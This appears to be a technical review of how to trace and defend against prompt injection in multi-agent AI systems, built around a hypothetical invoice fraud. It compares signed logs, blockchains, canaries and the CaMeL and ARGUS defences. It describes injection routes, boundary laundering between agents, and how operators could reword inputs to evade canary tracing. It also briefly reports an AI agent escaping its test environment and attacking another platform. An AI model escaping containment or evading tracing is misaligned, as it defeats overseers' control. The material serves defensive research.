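Another possibility is attested hardware, which has a protected area that can sign a statement of which program it ran. This could show, without a replay, that the Summariser ran the approved program. But Zhou notes that it isn't available for most hosted language models, and that an agent running on it could still acquire new tools unnoticed. A mathematical proof of the model's whole computation needs no special hardware but takes about 120 seconds per interaction.

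Zhou also proves that if one agent in the middle of a chain can't be checked, nobody can verify that the later agents' outputs came from a legitimate computation. Replaying the Payer would show only that it handled the Analyst's recommendation correctly. Tracing is still possible, though, because signed messages could show that 0932 went into the Analyst and 7715 came out.

### How BlockA2A works

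Zou and colleagues designed BlockA2A, a three-layer framework built around a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single one can rewrite it.

The identity layer gives each agent a pair of keys and a name on the blockchain. A document stored elsewhere contains the agent's public key and permissions. The blockchain holds a hash of this document and shows whether the agent's identity has been revoked. When the Analyst receives a message from the Summariser, it finds the Summariser's document, compares it with the hash, checks the message's signature and confirms that the Summariser has permission to make the request.

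BlockA2A's ledger layer records the start of a task as a hash of its participants, description and time. When the agents reach a milestone, each signs it, and BlockA2A combines the signatures into a single signature of fixed size. Large files stay off the blockchain, which holds only their hashes and locations.

The contract layer uses smart contracts, programs that run on the blockchain. They control which agents may use which resources and can halt a task. If a separate monitoring system detects a threat, it can trigger the contracts to withdraw an agent's permissions.

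Zou and colleagues measured computing time on one server with a local test blockchain. Signing a message took 0.2 milliseconds and checking the signature took 13.0. Starting a task took 35.0 milliseconds. At a milestone, combining the signatures took 45.4 milliseconds and updating the ledger took another 64.0. The three automatic responses to an attack took between 87 and 135 milliseconds. These times exclude network delays, which Zou and colleagues acknowledge could slow a real system.

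The evidence that BlockA2A stops attacks is much weaker. The paper calls its assessment empirical, but it explains how the design should counter each of ten attacks without reporting detection rates or false alarms. Its main check against prompt injection compares the hash of received text with a hash on the ledger, which can catch changes made in transit. But a newly fetched page has no hash on the ledger until someone records it, and the fraudster's page already contains 7715 by then, so the hashes would match.

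Zou and colleagues also say the ledger can identify the first agent to introduce a malicious prompt. That could work for exact copies, but once the Summariser rewords the page, the new text has a different hash. Because BlockA2A's messages don't record where their content came from, the ledger couldn't connect the two versions. Parent links would fix this and don't require a blockchain.

### What a blockchain adds to outside witnesses

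A blockchain would protect the Norvik log much as witnesses do, by keeping the root where the log's controller can't change it. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared five ways to protect a root, from leaving it with the operator to publishing it on a blockchain. They conclude that a public blockchain is worthwhile when the parties haven't already agreed on someone to trust. If they have, a shared public log or a time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler.

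The manufacturer already does business with the company that runs the Analyst, so the two could name witnesses in their contract. A blockchain would be more useful for an agent that deals with strangers.

Even then, the log's keeper has to announce in advance which blockchain account it uses, because it could otherwise publish two histories from two accounts. Somebody also has to preserve the entries and texts and provide them when asked, because the blockchain holds only the roots. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared the methods by whom each one requires people to trust, and didn't test their system against the alternatives.

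### Three recording systems from 2026

Agent Flight Recorder, Janus and NovaFabric all make later changes detectable, but each relies on different people and software to write the record honestly.

| System | Who writes the record | Whom a checker must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | Software at the point where the agent calls its tools | The operator, to record every action truthfully, and the blockchain, to preserve the roots |
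| Janus | One program that also decides whether an action may go ahead | The holder of that program's signing key |
| NovaFabric | Software around the agent, and a collector that signs the entries | The recording software, the collector, the key holder, the time-stamping service, and the log's operator and witnesses |

Seyedkazemi Ardebili sets out NovaFabric's assumptions in more detail, and several of them apply to the other systems too, so the longer list doesn't mean that NovaFabric is less secure. Janus is the most exposed to a dishonest operator because it has no outside witnesses. Anyone with its signing key could write a second, consistent history, and an auditor who had no earlier fingerprint of the log couldn't detect the switch.

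The systems also differ in what happens when recording fails. Janus saves the proposal, the decision and any approval before it allows an action. In one of its two modes, Janus itself holds the action, while in the other it relies on the agent's software to obey the decision. NovaFabric prioritizes the agent's work over recording and may drop entries when its local storage is full or the collector is unreachable. In tests on ten scenarios, NovaFabric captured every expected model call and every expected call through a standard tool interface, but its overall completeness score was 0.652 because it doesn't yet record some kinds of event.

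For payments, Janus's approach makes more sense, since a short delay does less harm than a transfer nobody can trace. Arslan tested it with a model that processed 50 invented loan applications. When the lending limit was missing from the model's prompt, the model approved six loans above it. An agent without Janus paid all six, and one with Janus refused them. The refusals came from a simple check of the amount, which Arslan points out would have worked without Janus. Janus added a signed record of each refusal and the reasons for it.

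That record could still contain a wrong amount. In another test, Arslan replaced the model's decisions with automatic approval of every application. Janus then paid four loans for which the agent had declared less than the applicant requested. The declared amounts were within the limit, so the loans passed the check.

### What the A2A protocol signs and records

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced, gives agents from different companies a common way to communicate. Version 1.0 includes rules for signing an Agent Card, the public description of an agent's address, abilities and login requirements. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the signer first puts the card into a standard layout, so differences in spacing or field order don't affect the signature.

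Signing is optional. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* reports that clients should check a signature when there is one. In the agent framework AG2, operators have to turn on signing and checking separately, as AG2's *Card Signing* explains.

A signed card could stop a fraudster from directing the manufacturer to a fake Analyst, but the signature doesn't cover the messages the real Analyst sends later. In 2025, Zou and colleagues described A2A as relying on HTTPS to authenticate messages. HTTPS protects a message in transit but gives neither company lasting proof of what the other sent.

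The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also defines tasks, messages, and requests to retrieve one task or list several. The manufacturer could use these requests to ask what the Analyst did, but the answer would come from the other company's server. Agents don't have to share their plans or how their tools work, so the answer might not include the supplier file that the Analyst read. The protocol allows extensions, so the companies could add parent links and signed receipts.

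### Storage and delay

| System | Added delay | Storage | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | 0.05 ms for a typical entry, about 30 ms when preparing a root for the blockchain | 512 bytes per entry, compared with 272 for a plain log | Simulated agent actions on one computer |
| Janus | 5.4 ms per approved step, or 13.5 ms with eight at once | About 490 bytes per entry | One laptop |
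| *Right to History* | Under 1.3 ms per action | 448 bytes for a proof from 10,000 entries | A prototype |

A thousand payments a day, with six 512-byte entries each, would take up about 3 megabytes a day, not counting the full texts. At the prices Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, publishing a root after every payment would cost about $6.89 per payment on Ethereum, or about 0.23 cents on a cheaper network built on top of it. Either would be affordable for an €18,400 payment, but the cheaper network makes more sense for small ones.

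Checking the log later is also fast. Janus verified a log of 100 million entries in just over four minutes. Heavy traffic slows these systems down. With 256 steps at once, the typical delay in Janus rose to 66 milliseconds. NovaFabric lost no records in a test with 314 machines, but it could accept only about 62 requests per second, and the slowest 1 per cent took at least 27 seconds.

If PeerReview must be guaranteed to eventually detect every fault, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of computers, which limits it to systems with hundreds of computers. If the operators accept a small chance of missing a fault, the number of messages grows much more slowly and PeerReview can handle far larger systems.

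### What the record can still miss

#### Unlogged channels

Receipts make it hard to hide a message, because both sides would have to leave it out of their records. But a memory read or a tool call may involve only one agent. If the Analyst reads a supplier file through software that the recorder doesn't cover, the log will have no entry for it and no sign that one is missing. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their system doesn't guarantee completeness. Running all tool calls through attested hardware would make the calls harder to hide, though an agent might still find a channel outside that hardware.

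Two dishonest agents can also agree to leave a message between them out of the record. PeerReview can't expose them either unless the message affects what an honest computer receives.

#### Stolen keys

After an agent's signing key is stolen, a signature shows only that someone had the key. The agent's operator could also disown a genuine message by claiming that the key was stolen. Timestamps from witnesses help with both problems, because entries the witnesses recorded before the theft remain credible, and the operator can't backdate a theft report.

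A cancelled key may not stop working immediately. In Janus, a task that began before the cancellation can continue to accept the old key until the task ends, so the manufacturer should also stop any unfinished payments that depend on that key.

#### Signed falsehoods

A valid signature doesn't make an entry true. If the Reader's harness changed 0932 to 7715 before writing entry 1, the investigator would trace the payment to a fraudulent page that never existed. The Summariser's receipt wouldn't help, because it would confirm only that the Reader had sent 7715.

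Besides a separate recorder, the outside services could provide evidence against the harness. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes a recent proposal, *Notarized Agents*, in which services sign receipts for the calls that agents make to them. A bank could do this for the payment in entry 6. For entry 1, Norvik's website would have to sign the page it sent, so the investigator could see that the page had said 0932.

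## Tracing an agent to the party that runs it

A signed record could show that the Analyst introduced account 7715, but "the Analyst" is only a name and a key. Its operator could copy it, rename it or restart it under a new account within minutes. To get its €18,400 back, the manufacturer has to find a person or a company.

The evidence linking an agent to its operator is often weak. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people commonly share their own passwords with agents, which makes it hard to establish who acted. An API key, the secret code a program uses to access an online service, doesn't prove identity either, because anyone who obtains the key can use it. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, bound to the user or system that operates it. Honest companies might follow this recommendation, but fraudsters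 have no reason to.

### Planting a signal for the model vendor to find

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify an agent's operator through the vendor that hosts its model. A victim sees what an agent does but not which account it uses. The vendor logs every model call against an account but doesn't see what the agent does with the reply. In 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its test, but the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

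Suppose an unknown agent keeps emailing the manufacturer in Norvik's name about other invoices. The protocol would work as follows:

1. An authorised party, such as the police, picks some signals at random from a prepared list, keeps the choice secret and writes them into a reply that the agent will read. These signals are called canaries.
2. The police note when the agent read the reply, then send the canaries and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
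3. Each vendor searches the sessions active in that window and counts how many of the canaries appear in each.
4. The vendor ranks the sessions that reach a set threshold. It can then investigate the accounts itself or return the list to the police.

If the operator isn't trying to hide, one made-up reference code is enough to trace the agent to them. The search found every code that the team put into a conversation or a test server's response. Codes on web pages sometimes got lost before they reached the model, but even when a language model first extracted the page's text, the best visible codes got through more than 60 per cent of the time.

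An operator who is hiding can destroy a code by having software reword everything before the vendor sees it. The team therefore also used properties of meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or a page's layout, which the vendor detects with a trained classifier. Each property is common, but a particular combination within a short window may be rare.

The team tested this on model-written conversations, real web pages, and sessions in which a small model tried to hack practice websites. It planted five properties each time. In the table, "targeted replacement" means the operator knows the whole list but not the secret choice, and rewrites every listed property it finds.

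| Setting | Needed for a match | Found, text unchanged | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted replacement | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Web pages held up best because they repeat their purpose in headings, menus and text. A short conversation may show a property only once.

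Keeping the choice secret forces a hiding operator to remove far more than the police planted. Suppose the list has $n$ properties, the police plant $k$ of them and the vendor needs $m$ for a match. An operator who removes a fixed set of $s$ properties from everything the agent reads escapes with probability

$$\sum_{\ell=k-m+1}^{\min(k,s)}\frac{\binom{s}{\ell}\binom{n-s}{k-\ell}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

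The list for conversations had 30 properties. When three out of five properties are enough for a match, removing half the list gives an even chance of avoiding one. Avoiding a match with certainty requires removing 28 of the 30.

This much rewriting should damage the agent's work, and some evidence suggests it does. In conversations with nine planted properties, targeted replacement doubled message length and removed 28 per cent of names and 27 per cent of numbers, details an invoice fraud would need. The vendor still found 84.7 per cent of the marked conversations. But the team didn't measure the damage with five properties, where replacement worked best, so evasion may do less damage to the work there.

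#### False matches and other limits

A false match rate of 1.5 per cent is a problem when a vendor has many customers. If 10,000 other conversations were active in the window, about 150 would match by accident. Requiring six of nine properties cuts the rate to 0.2 per cent, or about 20 conversations, but misses 21 per cent of the marked ones. The detection rates for web pages and hacking sessions may also be too high, because the marked texts were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the classifier more text to analyse.

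An exact match on a random code is strong evidence that a session read the planted message, while a match on style is only a reason to look at an account. Chocron and colleagues recommend that vendors review each result before acting on it and set the threshold according to the harm a false match could do.

The protocol also requires a vendor that hosts the model, keeps logs linked to accounts, searches them honestly and doesn't warn the operator. If the fraudster runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no vendor has logs to search. The authorised party must also get the canary in front of the agent, which fails if the party guesses wrongly where the agent will go next.

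Even a correct match identifies only an account. The fraudster may have opened it with a stolen card, or it may belong to a platform that runs agents for thousands of customers. If someone hijacked the agent, the account holder could be another victim. If a person wrote the false Norvik page by hand, there is no agent to trace.

### What signed delegation can show

An operator with nothing to hide can prove in advance who authorised its agent. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, proposes a signed token that travels with the task. For invoice 4471, it would work like this:

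1. The manufacturer's finance manager authorises the payment. Software creates a token with the manager's identity, the permitted task, a session number and an expiry time, and signs it.
2. Each agent that passes on the task adds an entry, called a hop, with its name and a short description of its action. The signature on each hop also covers the original authorisation and all earlier hops.
3. The recipient checks the signatures, the order of the hops, the expiry time and the session number. It needs the issuer's public key but no internet connection.

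As with a hash chain, a change to an earlier hop would show, but someone could remove the last hop unnoticed.

The first version of HDP uses the issuer's key for every signature. The Analyst's company could therefore add a hop only if the manufacturer signed it or handed over its private key. Either way, the signature wouldn't prove that the Analyst took part. Dalugoda plans separate keys for the next version.

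The token would be valid in all three histories of the Norvik payment, because the manager authorised payment of invoice 4471 and each agent passed on the task. Dalugoda acknowledges that injected text can also make a genuine agent add a genuine hop with a misleading description, which the protocol can't detect. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes such an agent as authorised, but its use as "not intended".

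*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping two graphs to separate these questions. A delegation graph shows how authority passed from a person to an agent, and a provenance graph shows where the content behind an action came from. In the Norvik case, the delegation graph would lead from the Payer back to the finance manager, and the provenance graph would lead back to the fraudster's page. Software should check both before the Payer sends money.

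A signature can also cover the details of a payment. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties a user's signed authorisation to a hash of the transaction. The hash would reveal a later change to the account number, but if 7715 was already on the form, the manager would have signed the fraudulent number. Asking people to approve everything may not help. NIST warns that frequent requests train them to click "allow" without reading.

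*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that one company's policy software still has no standard way to verify the authority of another company's agent.

### Checking the Analyst's log without seeing all of it

The manufacturer doesn't need a canary because it knows which company runs the Analyst, but it does need evidence held by that company. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* that no single company's records cover the whole chain in such cases, and that legal and privacy rules prevent companies from sharing all their logs.

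| Party | What it may hold | Why it may withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer | The web page, the Summariser's message, the payment order | It reveals prices, the company's cash position and perhaps an employee's fraud |
| The Analyst's company | The message the Analyst received, its supplier files, its instructions | It reveals other customers' data and trade secrets, and could make the company liable |
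| The model vendor | Copies of the Analyst's inputs and outputs | It has promised its customers confidentiality |
| The bank | The payment order and the identity of the owner of account 7715 | It owes its customers confidentiality |

The Analyst's company has the most useful evidence and a strong reason to hide it. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) try to address this problem with a scheme in which a company that provides an agent promises that the agent will follow certain rules, and backs that promise with a deposit held by a program on a blockchain. After each recorded action, the provider's software sends the customer a signed hash of the log so far, but the provider keeps the log itself.

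If the customer files a claim, the provider has three days to show the log to an independent verifier, who compares it with the hashes and checks whether the agent broke the rule. If the log is missing or doesn't match, the customer wins and is paid from the deposit, so the provider can't avoid paying by deleting it.

The system records tool calls and approvals. If it also recorded messages, the Analyst's company could promise that the account number in a recommendation would always match the one the Analyst received. The verifier would find that the Analyst broke this promise only in the case of the honest mix-up, and the manufacturer would learn this without seeing any other customer's files.

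In tests on three benchmarks, the system detected 63.6 per cent of runs in which an agent broke a rule, and wrongly flagged 6.7 per cent of the others. Detection rose to 79.8 per cent when the agents recorded approvals and similar details in separate fields instead of ordinary prose. But Hua and colleagues assume that the provider installs the recording software correctly and that the log is true when written, so the system wouldn't catch a harness that writes false entries.

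#### Revealing one entry at a time

The companies could also do without a verifier. With the Merkle tree described earlier, the Analyst's company could reveal one entry and prove that it belongs to the log. The company could reveal only favourable entries, but if each entry lists its parents, the manufacturer can see that the recommendation also relied on a supplier file and ask about it.

A hash doesn't always hide the text it was computed from. Suppose an outsider knows the exact wording of the Analyst's recommendation except for the last four digits of the account number. The outsider could hash all 10,000 possible versions and see which one matches. To prevent this, the software should add a long random value to each entry before hashing it, and reveal that value only to someone entitled to check the entry.

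More advanced cryptography can prove a fact about a log without revealing any of it. In 2025, Ko and colleagues considered such methods too slow for practical use between agents, but checking one disputed payment doesn't have to happen in real time.

### The privacy case against broad logging

A log detailed enough to trace 7715 also contains much else that the agents read, such as prices, staff names and customers' emails. If the agent is someone's personal assistant, its log may be close to a diary. Investigators can read all of this, and so can anyone who steals the log. NIST notes that logs often contain readable passwords and keys.

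Removing personal details afterwards is difficult. Chocron and colleagues did not release the raw conversation logs of their hacking tests because a few contained personal information that they couldn't anonymise without distorting the data. Dalugoda notes that a delegation token may count as personal data under EU law, but removing the person's identity from the token invalidates its first signature. Using an arbitrary code instead of the manager's name would avoid this, as long as the manufacturer keeps the key to the codes separately.

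Small disclosures can also reveal sensitive information when combined. In an example from Ko and colleagues, an outsider asks one company agent for the highest salary in a department and another for the name of the best-paid employee. Together, the answers reveal that employee's pay, though neither does alone. An investigator who requests one log entry at a time could similarly learn more than either company intended.

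Canary searches could harm innocent people. A government could use one to identify a journalist who gathers information with an agent, and every false match exposes a customer to unwarranted suspicion. Chocron and colleagues' design doesn't require operators to identify themselves continuously, and it keeps the search inside the vendor. They also want every request to be authorised, recorded and open to audit, but these safeguards depend on whoever authorises the requests.

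These objections are much stronger for personal assistants than for payment agents. Companies already keep invoices and bank records, so recording which agent passed on an account number reveals little more. The manufacturer could keep the hashes and parent links for years and delete the full texts after a few months. An investigator could then check a copy somebody else had kept against its hash, but couldn't recover a text everyone had deleted.

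### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* states that these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes, monitor the system after release and follow its operation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*.

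Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers (the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market) to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection laws, provide otherwise. FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026) explains that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems.

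These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to the following dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market before its date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

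Paying a supplier's invoice doesn't appear to be a high-risk use, so the Act probably wouldn't require any of the Norvik logs. Even for high-risk systems, none of the three articles requires signatures, hash chains or a copy held by an outsider, so a company could comply with them using a log that its own staff can edit. The 2026 amendment allows the EU's AI Office to inspect records, take copies and order companies to preserve data for the systems it supervises. The amendment doesn't give the office a way to tell whether a company changed its log before the inspection.

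In the United States, NIST is still deciding what guidance to write. In February 2026 it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invited comments on how to identify agents, how to manage their keys and whether to tie their identities to particular organisations, as well as on auditing, preventing parties from denying their actions and controls against prompt injection. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the summary of a November talk by Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), offers a summary of the comments but describes the project as only a possibility. For now, the manufacturer would have to write any right to check the Analyst's log into its contract.

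## Whether defences against particular attacks fail without tracing

To get a contractual right to check the Analyst's log, the manufacturer would have to spend money and give up some bargaining power. It might prefer to buy a better filter for web pages and not trace who wrote them. But Zou and colleagues argue that existing defences have no reliable way to trace interactions and attribute content, "rendering attack-specific mitigations ineffective". By attack-specific mitigations they mean defences against known attacks, such as filters for hostile prompts.

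### The argument in four premises

The paper makes this argument in a few sentences and leaves some steps unstated. A full version needs four premises:

1. Filters for known attacks miss new ones.
2. An attack that the filter misses can recur while its entry point stays open.
3. Closing the entry point requires knowing the origin.
4. Knowing the origin requires a verifiable history.

Zou and colleagues explicitly make the points about new attacks and verifiable histories. The points about recurrence and entry points are a reconstruction, but without them a filter's mistakes would not be a reason to want tracing.

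The conclusion is too strong even if all four premises are true. The premises show that some attacks could keep coming back, but a filter that stops most attacks is still useful when the rest return. The paper calls itself a position paper, and it doesn't isolate this conclusion in an experiment. Its measurements of BlockA2A cover computing time. A direct test would run the same filter with and without a verifiable history, let the attacker return, and count the repeat attacks.

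### The closest thing to a test

Paul and Nandy came closest to such a test when they added four defences, one at a time, to their system of six financial agents. The table shows how often attacks succeeded through each type of route.

| Defence added | User's input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Cascades through the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, apart from written instructions | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
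| Signed messages with a provenance record | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters at every agent's boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool access limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring of communication patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The provenance record names the agent that wrote a message, the task behind it and everyone who contributed earlier. Agents quarantine any message without a valid signature. These measures are a large part of what Zou and colleagues ask for, but they made no difference to attacks through web pages and other tool outputs. The filters cut those attacks from 43 to 9.5 per cent without any record of who wrote what.

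The results for messages between agents favour signing, but they are hard to explain. Paul and Nandy say that injected text can't forge a signature, but a hijacked agent's messages carry valid signatures. Signing should therefore stop outsiders who insert messages, but it isn't clear why it also stopped so many attacks that came from compromised agents.

The experiment also measured only whether each attempt succeeded. Nobody used the provenance record to find a source and close it, which is where tracing should help most. The experiment used a fixed set of 50 attack texts for each route, so an attacker who studied the filters might do better. The table therefore provides good evidence that filters can work without tracing, but little evidence about repeated attacks.

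### What filters miss

The premise that filters miss new attacks is well supported. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found across ten defences and five models that tests with fixed attacks often greatly overstate how well defences protect against attackers who adapt. However, some designs that restrict an agent's actions held up better.

Filters can also miss an attack because it contains nothing they are designed to detect. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter that Meta trained to recognise injected instructions. The filter caught 326 of 935 injected instructions but none of 108 pieces of false data. Attacks using false data succeeded 50 per cent of the time with the filter on, about as often as without it. Training the filter on more hostile instructions probably wouldn't help it detect false data such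 as a wrong account number.

Some filters can still help despite these results. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, G-Safeguard halved the attack success rate without a verifiable history. Zou and colleagues cite it as their example of prompt filtering, although it works by cutting off suspicious agents.

### How a missed attack comes back

In an illustrative case, the manufacturer's agents receive 100 hostile messages a day, all from one source, and a filter stops 95 per cent of them. Five get through each day, or 150 in 30 days. The table compares the manufacturer's options at the end of day 10.

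| Response after day 10 | Messages getting through each day | Total over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 150 |
| Isolate an agent that isn't on the messages' route | 5 | 150 |
| Block the source | 0 | 50 |
| Block the source, but the attacker finds another after five days | 0, then 5 | 125 |
| Improve the filter to 99 per cent | 1 | 70 |

Isolating the wrong agent does not affect the attack, and the manufacturer loses that agent's work. Blocking the source works best if the attacker has no other way in. If the attacker returns after five days, the better filter lets through fewer messages, at least until the attacker learns to evade it. Even the original filter was worth having, because without it 3,000 messages would have arrived.

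A missed attack can recur, but tracing helps less when the attacker can easily switch to another source. A fraudster may need only minutes to replace a web page that has been traced. A dishonest employee who controls one agent's set-up has fewer alternatives, so tracing the attack to that agent helps more.

An attack can also continue after the operator has removed its origin. *INFA-Guard* compared removing only the attacking agents with removing them and also correcting the agents they had persuaded. Without the correction, attack success after three rounds was 11 per cent higher for attacks through memory and 30 per cent higher for attacks through tools. An operator that traced 7715 back to the Reader and stopped there could leave the same number in the Analyst's notes.

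### Stopping the harm without finding the origin

The manufacturer can close an entry point by blocking a page, without knowing who wrote it. But it needs to know which page or agent to act on, unless it chooses a response that works wherever the false number came from.

| Response | Fraudster's page | Dishonest employee | Honest mix-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the page | Works until another page appears | No help: the page was accurate | No help: the page was accurate |
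| Replace the Summariser and its set-up | No help: the page still says 7715 | Works | No help: the Summariser was accurate |
| Reset every agent and clear its memory | The Reader reads the page again | The same set-up swaps the number again | The Analyst may confuse the files again |
| Hold payments to any account not on file for that supplier | Stops the payment | Stops the payment | Stops the payment |

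Resetting every agent is simple, and it can remove an injected instruction that survives only in the agents' memory, but clearing that memory also deletes useful notes. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) reports that attacks that reach memory can have long-lasting effects, so the reset has to include it.

Holding the payment is the strongest counterexample to the claim that defence depends on tracing. It stops the loss in all three histories, and the person who phones Norvik doesn't need to know which agent introduced 7715. It works because a payment is a single, recognisable action that can be checked reliably. But a false claim in a market report may influence dozens of later decisions, none of which looks dangerous enough to hold.

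### CaMeL

CaMeL (short for Capabilities for Machine Learning) applies the same idea more generally by limiting what untrusted data can do. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain, it works in four steps:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a short program for the task.
2. A second model, which can't use tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values such as an invoice number.
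3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its sources and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and either allows or denies the call.

If the fraudster's page also includes an instruction for the agents to email the manufacturer's supplier list to a stranger, that instruction can't add an email to the program the planning model has already written. CaMeL therefore prevents the email without identifying who wrote the instruction, or even detecting that the page contains one.

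A false account number is harder to stop. If the program reads the page and pays the account listed there, it runs exactly as written when it pays the false account, 7715. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that one of the two injections that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation was a payment directed by a document, which CaMeL's designers consider outside the threats it covers. In the other, an agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, which the benchmark's text-matching test counted as a successful attack. Cases from this same small group remained in four independent systems, so the paper treats them as a limit of tracking information flow rather than a flaw in any one design.

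A suitable policy could still help, for example by refusing any account number that comes from a web page. In the tests of false data, a strict version of CaMeL with such policies cut attack success from 49.1 per cent to zero. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* warns that complete policies are much harder to write for real systems. Strict policies also hinder legitimate work. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL, when rerun with its policies on, blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

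#### When labels stop at an agent's boundary

CaMeL's protection can fail between agents even if every agent uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. One agent fetched the applicants' data from a database, and another could send chat messages and emails. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

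The fetching agent and the coordinator both treated the database text as untrusted. The coordinator then put a summary of that text into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the injected instruction and added the email to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to the next. They prove that if any tool in a hierarchy of agents returns untrusted data, and the agents are flexible enough to pass tool results to one another, there is always some request that allows boundary laundering.

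The multi-CaMeL extension splits each request into an instruction, which can't depend on anything a tool returned, and labelled values, which the receiving agent's planning model can't read. It was tested on five models, with 949 attacks on each model under each set-up.

| Set-up | Average attack success | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% | 36.1% | 24.6% | 0.0% |
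| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents used boundary laundering. But most of the improvement came from two older models, and GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks without help, so a stronger attacker would better test what CaMeL adds for current models. The team also ran CaMeL without any policies on data, so the results show that multi-CaMeL prevents injected instructions from adding actions, but not that it would stop a false account number.

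On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, or by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. Most failures happened because the agents had to plan before seeing the data and couldn't later add a step they needed.

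CaMeL shows that a defender can block attacks without identifying the attacker, but it still needs reliable labels for where data came from. Within one company, trusted software can attach these labels as the agents work, and nobody outside has to verify them. But the Analyst's company could send wrong labels, so the manufacturer would have to find a way to check them or treat everything from the Analyst as untrusted. The second option is safe and needs no shared history, but it would delay many honest recommendations.

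### ARGUS

Another defence that doesn't require finding the origin is to correct false claims as they spread. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, which does this by placing a corrective agent on a limited number of links between agents.

In the first round, ARGUS chooses links that lie on many of the shortest paths through the network. The corrective agent checks each message sentence by sentence against the knowledge in its own model and rewrites false claims with an argument for the correction. It also infers the goal behind the misinformation. After each round, ARGUS moves to the links whose messages best match that goal, also considering how busy and how central each link is.

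The team tested ARGUS on MisinfoTask, a new set of 108 realistic tasks, each with four to eight plausible false arguments and the correct facts. They planted the arguments in an agent's instructions, a tool or a shared store of documents. A language model then scored, from 0 to 10, how closely the final answer matched the goal of the misinformation. The table averages the results over four models from 2024 and all three injection routes.

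| Defence | Misinformation score (lower is better) | Tasks completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 71% |
| Agents check their own information | 4.4 | 72% |
| G-Safeguard | 3.9 | 71% |
| ARGUS | 3.4 | 78% |

Li and colleagues report that ARGUS lowered the misinformation score by 28.17 per cent and improved task success by a relative 10.33 per cent, or about seven percentage points. Without an attack, the agents completed 87 per cent of the tasks, so ARGUS recovered less than half of the task success lost to the attacks.

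ARGUS must use complete logs of the agents' conversations to find where the false claim is travelling, but it doesn't identify an author or need signatures. When the team stopped ARGUS from moving between rounds, it lost between 63 and 76 per cent of its effect on the misinformation score, depending on the route. This suggests that limited tracing is valuable even when nobody wants to assign blame.

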